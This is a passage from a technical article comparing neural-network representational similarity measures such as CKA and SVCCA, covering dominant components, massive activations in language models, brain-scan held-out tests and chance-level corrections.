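| Separates levels of training augmentation | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
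| Falls with the distance between layers | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

CKA does better in 14 of the 18 comparisons, SVCCA does better in two, and they tie in two. CKA's advantage is largest for images and for the distance between layers, which agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' result for convolutional networks. For language, the two scores perform nearly equally well on every test except layer distance.

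SVCCA's two wins are both on the test with random labels. But for graphs, a measure that compares only how evenly each representation spreads out its examples scores 0.90 on this test, while SVCCA scores 0.80. The test is therefore weak evidence for SVCCA's weights, because a measure can separate these networks quite well without comparing their singular directions.

In *ReSi*, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs across all tests, networks and datasets. The best overall choice for images is Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each example has the same nearest neighbours in both representations. CCA-based measures generally do worse than measures that, like CKA, compare tables of similarities between examples. *ReSi* compares only the last hidden layer, except in its test of layer distance, so its rankings may not hold for other layers.

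The choice of score still affects conclusions in current research. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, networks made to forget part of their training data look more similar to a network retrained without that data under SVCCA than under CKA. A researcher who used only SVCCA would therefore get a more favourable picture of how well the forgetting had worked. *ReSi* doesn't settle which score is right here, because it has no test for networks of this kind.

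Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well different measures separate families of image models, such as convolutional networks and Transformers. They tested representational similarity analysis, which is closely related to CKA, and a measure that allows any linear map between representations, but not SVCCA or CKA themselves. Using 35 models, they calculated the gap between similarities within and across families, in units of the typical spread. The gap was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for the unrestricted linear map. These results indirectly support counting scale, but only if models of the same family really are more alike inside. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion rests on human intuition and that models from different families may converge.

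More recent work has extended CKA instead of returning to equal weights. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) convert a layer's centred Gram matrix into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk from one example to another. Raising this matrix to a power t gives the probabilities for t steps, and they call the comparison of two such matrices multi-scale CKA. With dot products as the kernel, the power leaves the singular directions unchanged and raises each component variance to the power t. The weight of an overlap is then λ_i^t μ_j^t instead of λ_i μ_j. For network A from the earlier example, two steps would change the ratio between its two weights from 9:1 to 81:1.

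Khandaita and Gerken also build a multi-scale version of distance correlation, another measure that compares tables of similarities between examples. For both CKA and distance correlation, they add a version that combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks. Between them, the new measures achieve the best results so far on *ReSi*'s two prediction-based tests for language and image models, and also on a benchmark that uses out-of-distribution data. Multi-scale CKA moves even further from SVCCA's equal weights than ordinary CKA does, so any improvement that comes from the power t, rather than from combining layers, would be evidence against equal weighting.

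## What happens when one component carries most of the variance?

When one component has nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA measures little more than whether the two dominant directions match. Suppose the largest component in each layer has 95 per cent of the variance and fifty smaller ones have 0.1 per cent each. The dominant component contributes 95² = 9,025 to CKA's normaliser, and the fifty smaller ones together contribute 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, which is under 0.01 per cent of the total. SVCCA with a 99 per cent cut-off keeps the dominant component and forty of the smaller ones, and weights all 41 equally, so the small components have 40/41 of the weight.

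CKA and SVCCA differ even more here than in the ten-component example. If two such layers share only the dominant direction, CKA is 0.9999 and SVCCA is 0.02. If they share only the fifty small directions, CKA is below 0.0001 and SVCCA can be as high as 0.98.

SVCCA and CKA stop disagreeing once the dominant component holds 99 per cent of the variance, because SVCCA's cut-off then removes every other component. In some language models, the dominant component holds more than that.

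### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network and plotted the scores as a grid. Small networks produced a checkerboard, because layers just after a residual connection resembled each other more than they resembled the layers in between. Wider or deeper networks produced a large square of high scores, mostly in the later layers, where many consecutive layers were nearly identical by CKA. They call this square the block structure.

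The block appeared in every training run of the large networks tested, though its size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without residual connections. Training on less data produced blocks in narrower networks too, so its appearance depends on the network's size relative to its training set.

Three measurements link the block to the first component. The first component explains a large share of the variance in layers inside the block, but only a small share in networks without a block. The grid of overlaps between layers' first components looks much like the CKA grid. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly vanished.

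The same dominant component that raises similarity between layers of one network lowers it between training runs. In networks that differed only in their random seed, layers outside the block were fairly similar across networks, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. So the dominant component stays almost unchanged through dozens of layers of one network but differs between networks of the same design.

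### A few images produce the block

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) measured how far each test image's activations extend along the dominant component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant datapoints were the same throughout the block and looked alike. In one 164-layer network they all had blue backgrounds, and in a second network that differed only in its seed they had white backgrounds.

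A small group can dominate for the same reason that the shifted examples did in Davari and colleagues' tests. Suppose a share ρ of the images lies a distance c from the rest along one direction, and all other variation has an average squared length of r² per image. The component that separates the group then explains

ρ(1 − ρ)c² / (ρ(1 − ρ)c² + r²)

of the variance. With 1 per cent of the images at a distance of 50r, that is 96 per cent.

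The singular direction of this component has roughly one value for images in the group and another for the rest. Two layers with the same group therefore have almost the same dominant direction, and CKA between them is close to 1. If two networks have different groups, each with 10 per cent of the images, the overlap between their dominant directions is (1/9)², or about 0.01. This explains why scores are high between layers of the same network and low between networks trained from different seeds.

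Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of these images by removing the 10 per cent most dominant images from the test set and recomputing CKA without changing the networks. The block disappeared in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1 per cent was enough. The linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks, but the blocks depended on the dominant images with every kernel they tried.

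### Is the block an artefact?

The large activations respond to features of the images. Nguyen and colleagues took the top left pixel of each dominant image and filled a whole image with its colour. The network whose dominant images were blue responded more strongly to solid blue than to the original photographs, and much less to solid white. The network whose dominant images were white did the reverse. In networks trained on tissue slides, the dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

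Evidence that doesn't depend on CKA also suggests that layers in the block are partly redundant. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer. Accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but improved little inside a block. They also deleted residual units one at a time from the end of each stage, keeping the connections that bypass them. In networks with a block, deletions in the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy.

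But the network doesn't need the dominant component for its task. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20 per cent of the variance. The penalty removed the block without lowering accuracy, and slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on small training sets. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also weakened the block.

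The block therefore reflects a real similarity between layers, but a narrower one than the grid of scores suggests. Consecutive layers carry forward the same strong signal for a small group of images. CKA gives almost no information about what those layers do with the other images, and each layer may still change their representation considerably. The classifiers and the deletion test are better evidence of redundancy because they don't weight components by variance.

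Nguyen and colleagues point out that these results come from large networks trained on fairly small datasets. Large language models are trained on much more data, but they also have dominant components, for a different reason.

### Massive activations in language models

In language models, each row of the representation is usually one token (a word or part of a word). Many of these models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few neurons at a few tokens, often the first token. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), early feed-forward layers write these values to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention from other tokens. The values can be mostly independent of the text.

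Delisle and Tan measured how much variance the first component explains in the middle layer of several models, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. They then recomputed the components without the first token of each passage.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text marker | 98% | 91% |
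| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start-of-text marker | 9% | 9% |

In GPT-2, about 1 per cent of the tokens account for nearly all of the first component's dominance. Leaving out the first position removes the dominance equally well in Llama, but only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, other tokens also have massive activations. In Pythia and Qwen, the first component remains dominant either way.

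The paper is about sparse autoencoders, but the components' shares of variance also determine what CKA and SVCCA measure. If the first component carries 97 per cent of the variance in each of two models and marks the same first tokens in both, CKA is above 0.99 even if the models have nothing else in common. SVCCA with a 99 per cent variance cut-off would keep many smaller components of GPT-2 but only one component of Qwen-2.5-7B.

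How much the first component dominates also varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, it accounts for 10 per cent of the variance after the first layer and between 87 and 93 per cent from the fourth layer to the ninth. Its share falls to 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, its share stays near 4 or 5 per cent in every layer, so training creates the dominance. If the dominant direction is the same from the fourth layer to the ninth, CKA between any two of these layers is at least 0.998. A grid of CKA scores would then show a block of high scores much like those found in image networks.

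The dominant component's share of the variance also depends on passage length. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, counting from zero, Delisle and Tan found that it was 88 per cent with 128-token passages, 67 per cent with 512 tokens and 33 per cent with 2,049. Longer passages contain fewer first tokens per thousand tokens. Two researchers who compare the same models on the same text could therefore get different CKA scores if they split it into passages of different lengths.

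Vision Transformers have a similar problem. In DINOv2, the first component explains 96 per cent of the variance among image patches. Training the model with registers, which are extra tokens it can use as storage, reduces this to 4 per cent.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, compared Qwen3-4B with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training the small model to imitate the large one. The two models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, but the large model solved 83 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and the small one 24 per cent. CKA also failed to identify corresponding layers. Layer 6 of the large model was the best match for every one of the small model's layers 1 to 15. In the convolutional networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested, by contrast, CKA had found the right layer almost every time.

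### The top three components in LLaMA-2

A dominant component can come from tokens other than the first. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) represented each prompt by its last token only. They computed the average CKA between each layer of LLaMA-2 chat models and its neighboring layers, then looked for the components responsible for drops in CKA.

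They applied CCA to only the largest components of neighbouring layers, which amounts to SVCCA with a fixed number of components. With one component, the correlation stayed close to 1 at every layer. With three, it followed the CKA curve, including the sharp drops at layers 4 and 12 of the 7-billion-parameter model. With ten, it no longer did. So the largest component was stable, and the drops in CKA came mainly from the second and third.

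For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation across layers between the three-component CCA scores and CKA was 0.86 to 0.95 on four of five datasets. On the fifth, the instruction dataset Alpaca, it was 0.41 with three components and 0.79 with four. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 0.88 to 0.94 on all five datasets. These correlations show only that the two scores rise and fall together over a few dozen layers. Recomputing CKA without the second and third components would give stronger evidence.

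Still, a score that depends on three components can be informative. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets, then put small groups of the original layers back into the fine-tuned models to see which replacements did the most damage. The damage was greatest around layers with a low CKA to their neighbours, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97, but this relationship was weak or absent in the base version of LLaMA-2.

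The largest component, which has the most weight in CKA, mostly controlled the format of the model's answers. When Liu and colleagues deleted it at layer 12 of the 7-billion-parameter model, 87 per cent of the answers kept their meaning, but many lost stock openings such as "Sure!". In their worked example, deleting the top three components made the model assess each answer option in turn instead of going straight to a conclusion. Deleting ten changed little more.

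### Irrelevant activity can lower CKA

When only one of two layers has a dominant component, that component can hide their agreement in everything else. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes this as a loophole in a method that trains a network on a task while penalising its similarity to an earlier network, in the hope that it finds a different solution. If the penalty is CKA, the new network can lower it by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with strong activity unrelated to the task.

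The derivation assumes that this activity is random noise in many neurons. The Gram matrix of such noise is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that every example is equally unlike every other. When the noise is strong enough, CKA between the clean representation and the noisy one approaches

√(participation ratio of the clean representation / n)

The participation ratio is at most k, the number of clean dimensions, which gives the √(k/n) bound mentioned earlier.

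Noise in a single component lowers CKA even more. Suppose a clean layer has ten components with variance 1, and a second layer has the same ten plus one noise component with variance v. Ignoring chance overlaps, CKA is √10 / √(10 + v²):

| Variance of the noise component | Its share of the second layer | CKA | Plain CCA | SVCCA, 99% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
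| 100 | 91% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0 |

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* notes that CCA avoids the loophole because both layers contain the same ten patterns. SVCCA avoids it only while the noise is moderate, since a strong enough noise component pushes the shared components below the cut-off. For its penalty, the paper uses linear regression from the new network to the old one, which still fits perfectly if the old solution is present. Regression in the other direction has the same weakness as CKA.

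Something similar may explain part of the low CKA between blocks in networks with different seeds. When Nguyen and colleagues used training methods that weakened or removed the block, networks with different seeds became more similar. This fits the idea that the dominant components had obscured similarity in the smaller ones, although the training methods may also have changed the smaller components.

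### Removing the dominant part before scoring

One response is to remove the dominant component and compute CKA on the rest. In the example with fifty small components, removing the dominant one from both layers leaves fifty components with equal weights, so CKA becomes their mean squared CCA. For two layers that share only the dominant direction, the score falls from 0.9999 to 0.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly removed neurons instead of components. Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by average absolute activation and dropped the top 1 per cent (20 of 2,048 in the small Qwen3 model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one). The most similar layers of the two models were then closer in relative depth. But none of the small model's layers had its best match among layers 16 to 26 of the large one, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

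Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used CKA to compare GPT-2's activations on clean text with its activations on text containing typos, replaced words or shuffled tokens. They excluded the five neurons with the highest variance, and CKA generally fell as the corruption increased, most for typos and random characters. If they had included all the neurons, the scores might have changed much less, because the massive activation at the first token is largely the same whatever text follows.

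Removing neurons can leave part of a component behind. In network A from the first example, neuron 1 has the higher variance. Deleting it leaves neuron 2, where the cat–dog pattern still accounts for 84 per cent of the variance. Deleting the first component would have removed the pattern. Dropping neurons works for massive activations because they occur in only a few neurons, but the result then changes if the representation is rotated. If a rotation spread the same massive component over all 2,048 neurons, dropping 20 of them would hardly reduce it.

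Ranking neurons by variance, as Chan and colleagues do, matches what CKA uses more closely than ranking them by average absolute activation. A neuron with a large but constant activation has a high average absolute value, but centring removes its effect on CKA.

A third option is to leave out examples, as in the test with dominant images. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length. This removed 0.8 per cent of the tokens at an early layer and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. All neurons and patterns remain in the comparison, but the score then applies only to ordinary tokens.

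### What removal may discard

The dominant component can be essential to the model even if it contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing the component's value at every token with its overall average while the model was running. In a second test, they used the average for each token's position in the passage instead. The table gives the model's loss when predicting the next token (lower is better).

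| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss in these models by at most about 0.01. GPT-2 and Llama therefore need the component, but a fixed value for each position is enough. Qwen also needs some of the variation between tokens at the same position.

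Removing the first component loses almost nothing if the aim is to compare what the layers encode about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topic. For GPT-2, average accuracy was 80.0 per cent both with and without the first component. Across eight models, removing it changed the average by less than 0.2 percentage points. A classifier given only the first component was right 38 to 40 per cent of the time.

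The massive neurons that inflated the similarity score are harder to dismiss because they were evidently still useful as a training target. Yang and colleagues expected that these neurons were interfering with the small Qwen3 model's training as it learned to imitate the large one's internal states, so they left them out of the training objective. Accuracy fell from 11.3 to 5.6 per cent in the version that imitated the states of all layers throughout training, and by 10 and 13 points in two versions that also trained on the large model's predictions throughout. Each result comes from one training run, but accuracy fell in all three.

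Removing the largest components can also discard real agreement. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, networks with different seeds share these components most reliably, and in LLaMA-2 the largest components influence how the model answers. A low score after removal could mean that the layers agree on the main pattern and differ only in details.

It is also unclear how many of the largest components to remove. In the earlier example layer with variances of 1/i, removing the first component leaves the second with 39 per cent of the weight in CKA, and after ten removals the eleventh still has 9 per cent. The spectrum has no natural stopping point, so the choice is as arbitrary as SVCCA's cut-off for the smallest components.

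Massive activations are an easier case because one component is far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and measured what share of the 50 most important features in one had a match in the other. The share was 4 per cent with all components included and 86 per cent without the first. Removing 2 to 50 components gave 74 to 90 per cent, so almost all of the improvement came from removing the first.

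Computing CKA with and without the dominant component shows whether that component determines the result. In Nguyen and colleagues' networks without a block, the grid of scores looked much the same either way. If the scores change a lot, both versions are worth reporting, because the score with the component describes that component and the score without it describes the rest, which may be signal or noise.

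## Do the small components hold shared information or noise?

In human visual cortex, small components hold information that different people share. The evidence for artificial networks is less direct. SVCCA and CKA scores can't settle the question by themselves, because CKA gives very little weight to small components and SVCCA counts accidental matches between them along with real ones.

"Noise" also means different things for brain recordings and trained networks. A person who sees the same photograph twice produces two different brain scans, so every recording contains some measurement noise. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time, so even its smallest component is a fixed function of the input. That component can still be noise in the sense that SVCCA's cut-off assumes, if it results from the random seed and no other network has it. One way to check is to look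 for the same component in a second brain or network, testing the match on examples that weren't used to find it.

### A held-out test on brain scans

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, ran this kind of test on scans of eight people, each of whom had looked at up to about 10,000 photographs. All eight had seen the same 766 photographs at least twice. Each person's representation has one row per photograph and one column per voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), with 12,000 to 18,000 voxels in all. To compare two people, the researchers did the following:

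1. They divided the shared photographs into eight parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other seven parts, they computed the covariance between every voxel of one person and every voxel of the other, and took the SVD of this table. It gives a ranked list of paired patterns, each made of a weighted sum of the first person's voxels and a weighted sum of the second's. The pair with the largest covariance comes first.
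3. They applied the same weights to the photographs they had set aside and computed the covariance of each pair again.
4. They repeated this with each part set aside in turn and averaged the results, pooling neighbouring ranks into bins that widen with rank.
5. They shuffled one person's held-out responses 5,000 times to see how much covariance arises by chance.

The third step uses new photographs to separate real matches from accidental ones. Singular values are never negative, so the second step finds some covariance even between unrelated recordings. On new photographs, the covariance of an accidental match is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its expected value is zero.

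The covariance between people stayed above chance over slightly more than two orders of magnitude of ranks (past rank 100) and fell roughly as the rank to the power −1.5. When Gauthaman and colleagues compared two viewings by the same person, which let them use all of that person's photographs, the range was almost four orders of magnitude. They also divided the covariance shared by two people by the repeatable variance within each. This ratio stayed high over many ranks, although a part specific to each person gradually appeared. A second set of scans, of people looking at pictures of objects, gave a similar shared spectrum.

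The evidence at high ranks applies to groups of components rather than single ones. Each held-out part has about 96 photographs, so a single correlation has a chance error of about 1/√96, or 0.10, and a true correlation of 0.05 could not be distinguished from chance. Averaging fifty pairs reduces the error to about 0.014 if their errors are independent, which is small enough to detect that correlation. Even with pooling, the estimates were least reliable at ranks close to the number of photographs, and they improved with more photographs.

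### Why CKA would have missed it

Gauthaman and colleagues also compared people using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA. They then reduced one person's data to its ten largest components and repeated the comparison. The RSA score was nearly the same, so components beyond about the tenth had almost no effect on it.

Kang and colleagues note that RSA and CKA become equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step. The version of RSA here measured similarity by correlation instead of dot products, which changes the numbers, but the largest components still largely determine the score. To see the effect in CKA itself, suppose a layer has 765 components whose variances fall as the rank to the power −1.5. The first ten hold 79 per cent of the variance and 99.6 per cent of the sum of squared variances, so CKA between the full layer and a copy that keeps only those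 ten is 0.998. SVCCA with a 99 per cent cut-off would keep about 420 components and give the first ten only 2 per cent of the weight.

The held-out method splits CKA's numerator into parts and tests each part on new examples. The numerator is the sum of squared dot products between the neurons of the two layers, which equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared singular values of the covariance table from the second step. CKA squares these singular values before adding them, so the small ones contribute little to the total. The SVD of the table ranks patterns by how strongly they vary together in both brains, so a pattern that is large in one brain and absent from the other ranks low. The paired patterns are therefore not quite the same as either brain's own singular directions.

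### Small components that differ between people

A component that two people don't share may not be noise. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, used the same decomposition on scans of 43 people watching four films. They identified the paired patterns from three films and tested them on the fourth. The shared covariance was above chance up to rank 150 in every region they examined.

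They then tested whether the differences between people were stable. For each range of ranks, they made two tables of how similar each pair of people was, one from the odd-numbered films and one from the even-numbered films. The two tables agreed better than chance past rank 100. Tables from the same range of ranks also agreed more closely than tables from different ranges, so the small components did not just repeat the differences found in the large ones.

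After the films, the participants described what they remembered. Han and Bonner used a language model to represent the meaning of each description numerically, and found that people with similar brain responses gave similar accounts. The link was significant for ranks 1 to 10 and for ranks 11 to 100. After they removed the effect of ordinary voxel-by-voxel similarity, the link for ranks 11 to 100 remained in three of the four regions, but not in early visual cortex. These are correlations, and memory of a film depends on much besides vision, but they would be hard to explain if the smaller components were only measurement noise.

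Some of the low-variance structure may also have a meaning people can recognise. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) approximates a table of similarities S by WW^T, where W has no negative entries. Each column of W is a dimension, such as "animate" or "round", and each example has some amount of it. In simulations with known dimensions, RSA often missed those that contributed little variance, while the new method detected them reliably. On real data, the method found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset, including colour and animacy in CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

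I give this less weight than the held-out tests. The evidence of an advantage for low-variance dimensions comes from simulations, and the columns of W need not be orthogonal, so one readable dimension can be spread over several large and small components. Mahner and colleagues also warn that if the method uses too many dimensions, the extra ones can look meaningful while fitting noise.

### The evidence from artificial networks

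The closest comparison on artificial networks is the Gram matrix test by Kornblith and colleagues. They multiplied one network's singular directions by the other network's Gram matrix, and only those with the largest singular values kept pointing the same way. That seems to favour the view that the rest are noise, but the test is very strict for small components.

Suppose a minor direction u of the first network has an overlap of 0.99 with a minor direction of the second and an overlap of 0.01 with the second network's dominant direction, which has 100 times the variance. Multiplying u by the second Gram matrix strengthens the dominant part a hundredfold relative to the rest, so the result points mostly along the dominant direction. Its cosine with u is only 0.20, even though u has an almost perfect match in the second network. Kornblith and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison on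 held-out images. The experiment shows that the large components recur across seeds, but it doesn't show whether the small ones do.

Their layer-matching test on Transformers suggests that some small components recur across networks, since plain CCA did better than SVCCA, which discards them. The comparison used 75,804 tokens, so chance matches are an unlikely explanation. Deleting BERT's small components lowered probing accuracy, so they also carry some usable information, but that test used a single network and doesn't show what two networks share.

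### How sampling mixes similar components

One reason to treat small components as noise is that their singular directions can be hard to estimate, even when the components are real and shared. Kang and colleagues found that recording only some of the neurons distorts the directions of small components more than those of large ones.

Take two components with variances λ_1 and λ_2. Over the whole layer, their neuron directions are orthogonal. Over a random sample of N neurons they are slightly correlated, typically by about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. The SVD of the sample must return orthogonal directions, so it rotates both singular directions by an angle θ, where approximately

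tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 × √(λ_1 λ_2) / (λ_1 − λ_2)

The gap between the variances is in the denominator of the formula for the rotation, so the estimated directions rotate further from the true ones when the variances are close. With network A's variances of 900 and 100, the rotation is about 2° and each estimated direction has an overlap of 0.999 with the true one. With variances of 110 and 100, the rotation is 32° and the overlap drops to 0.72.

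Small components are vulnerable to mixing because their variances are usually close together. If the variances fall as the rank to the power −1.2, component 1 has 2.3 times the variance of component 2, but component 50 has only 2 per cent more than component 51. The same overlap formula gives 0.99 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second, where 0.5 would mean complete mixing. In practice component 50 also mixes with its other neighbours, so the real overlap is even lower.

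A component can even vanish from the sample. In a standard model with n examples, N neurons, one large component and many equal small ones, the estimated direction of the large component stays close to the true one only if the component is above a critical size. Below that size, the estimate is spread over all the other directions, and its overlap with the true direction is of the order of 1/n, about what a random direction would have. The critical size is 1 + √(n/N) times the variance of the small components, or about 4.2 times with 1,000 examples and 100 neurons.

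Kang and colleagues tested their theory on ResNet18, an image classifier, by comparing a full layer's activations with those of random samples of its neurons. The measured overlaps matched the predictions, and CKA between the sample and the full layer fell as the sample shrank. Sampling only a few neurons therefore makes related representations look less similar than they are.

Mixing doesn't always affect the scores. SVCCA with squared correlations adds up all the overlaps between the components it keeps, and the total depends only on the spaces those components span. Mixing components 50 and 51 therefore doesn't change the score if SVCCA keeps both, but mixing a component it keeps with one it drops does.

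To correct for sampling, Kang and colleagues assume that the true variances follow a power law, estimate how much mixing this implies, and look for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with identical populations, the corrected similarity was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. But they could recover only the leading overlaps, because the information about the small components is lost in the mixing. The leading overlaps are enough to correct CKA, but they leave open whether the small components hold shared information or noise.

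Researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network, but only on a limited number of examples, so the same calculation applies with examples in place of neurons. If we compute components 50 and 51 from 1,000 images, their neuron directions overlap by at most about 0.68 with those we would get from unlimited images. The mixture of patterns behind a match at rank 50 may therefore change from one set of images to another.

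### What unrelated layers score

Using few examples makes unrelated layers look similar, which is the opposite of the effect of having few neurons. Suppose two layers have 512 neurons each, every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and we compare the layers on 1,000 examples. The expected mean squared CCA is about 0.51, and the expected CKA is about 0.34.

The CCA figure follows from the overlaps. As before, two unrelated directions have an expected overlap of 1/(n − 1), or 1/999 here. There are 512 × 512 overlaps, and CCA divides their sum by 512:

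512 × 512 × (1/999) / 512 = 512/999 = 0.51

Centring leaves 999 dimensions. Two 512-dimensional spaces must share at least 512 + 512 − 999 = 25 of them, so 25 canonical correlations are exactly 1. The unweighted mean of the correlations is about 0.65.

The CKA figure follows from the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is an example's dot product with itself, which is about 512. The off-diagonal dot products scatter around zero with a typical size of √512, or about 23. When CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the 1,000 diagonal products add up to 1,000 × 512², or 262 million. The squared entries of each matrix add up to about 774 million, with 262 million from the diagonal and about 512 million from the rest. CKA is then 262/774, or 0.34.

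Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a general approximation in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. For two layers of p neurons each, it reduces to p/(p + n + 1). Here that is 512/1,513, which is again 0.34. The next table applies both formulas to other sizes.

| Neurons in each layer | Examples | Mean squared CCA, unrelated layers | CKA, unrelated layers |
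|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Chance CKA is close to its highest when neurons are independent and have equal variance. With the 1/i spectrum from earlier, it is only about 0.03 at 1,000 examples. Plain CCA's chance level doesn't drop in the same way, because it depends on the number of components and not on their sizes. Equal weights make SVCCA sensitive to both shared minor components and accidental matches.

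### When neurons are as many as examples

The value of 1.00 in the table follows from the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues mentioned at the start. When there are at least as many neurons as examples, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all full-rank representations.

Let X and Y be tables with n rows, p columns and rank n, where p is at least n. We can add p − n rows to each to make square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so A turns X into Y. A score that invertible linear maps don't change must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation. If the data are centred, the maximum rank is n − 1 instead of n.

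The theorem does not apply to SVCCA because SVCCA uses a cut-off. Once it has dropped enough components, the reduced representation no longer spans the space of possible patterns. SVCCA also lacks the full invariance that the theorem requires, because stretching the representation can change which components it keeps.

In practice, how well SVCCA escapes the theorem depends on how many components its cut-off removes. For two unrelated layers that each keep k components over n examples, the expected mean-square SVCCA is k/(n − 1). If each layer has 2,048 independent Gaussian neurons and there are 1,000 examples, a 99 per cent cut-off keeps roughly 930 of the 999 components, and unrelated layers score about 0.93. If the spectrum is steep and the cut-off keeps 57 components, they score 0.06. CKA escapes the theorem without a cut-off because stretching changes its weights. But unrelated layers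 still get substantial CKA scores when there are few examples, as the table shows.

### Removing the chance level

Debiased CKA removes the source of the 0.34 by setting the diagonal of both Gram matrices to zero, so that no example is compared with itself, and adjusting the centring to match. Unrelated layers then score about zero, and the range becomes −1 to 1.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures. For brain scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the original recordings than with the shuffled ones. For recordings of the brain's magnetic field (MEG), it was the same with both. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data, and for the original data it was slightly positive for the scans and zero for MEG. Someone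 who had used only ordinary CKA could have reported that both classifiers resembled the MEG recordings.

The correction keeps CKA's weights, so minor components still barely affect a debiased score. It also corrects only for the limited number of examples. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out a second bias that arises when the neurons are also a sample. CKA's normaliser compares each representation with itself, which includes pairing every neuron with itself. These pairs make the normaliser too large and CKA too small, which fits the underestimates that Kang and colleagues found.

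Null calibration works for any score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the examples of one representation, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ and rescale the observed score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

In the Gaussian example, the threshold is about 0.51 for mean squared CCA and 0.34 for CKA. Calibration would reduce a raw score of 0.60 to 0.18 for CCA and 0.39 for CKA. For CKA, the calibration closely matches the analytical correction. Calibration can also correct for searching many pairs of layers and reporting the best one, if each shuffle repeats the whole search.

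Calibration weakened some of the evidence for a widely discussed finding that vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and SVCCA lost its upward trend as well. The correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Much of the apparent convergence in CKA and SVCCA therefore came from the larger models being wider and deeper.

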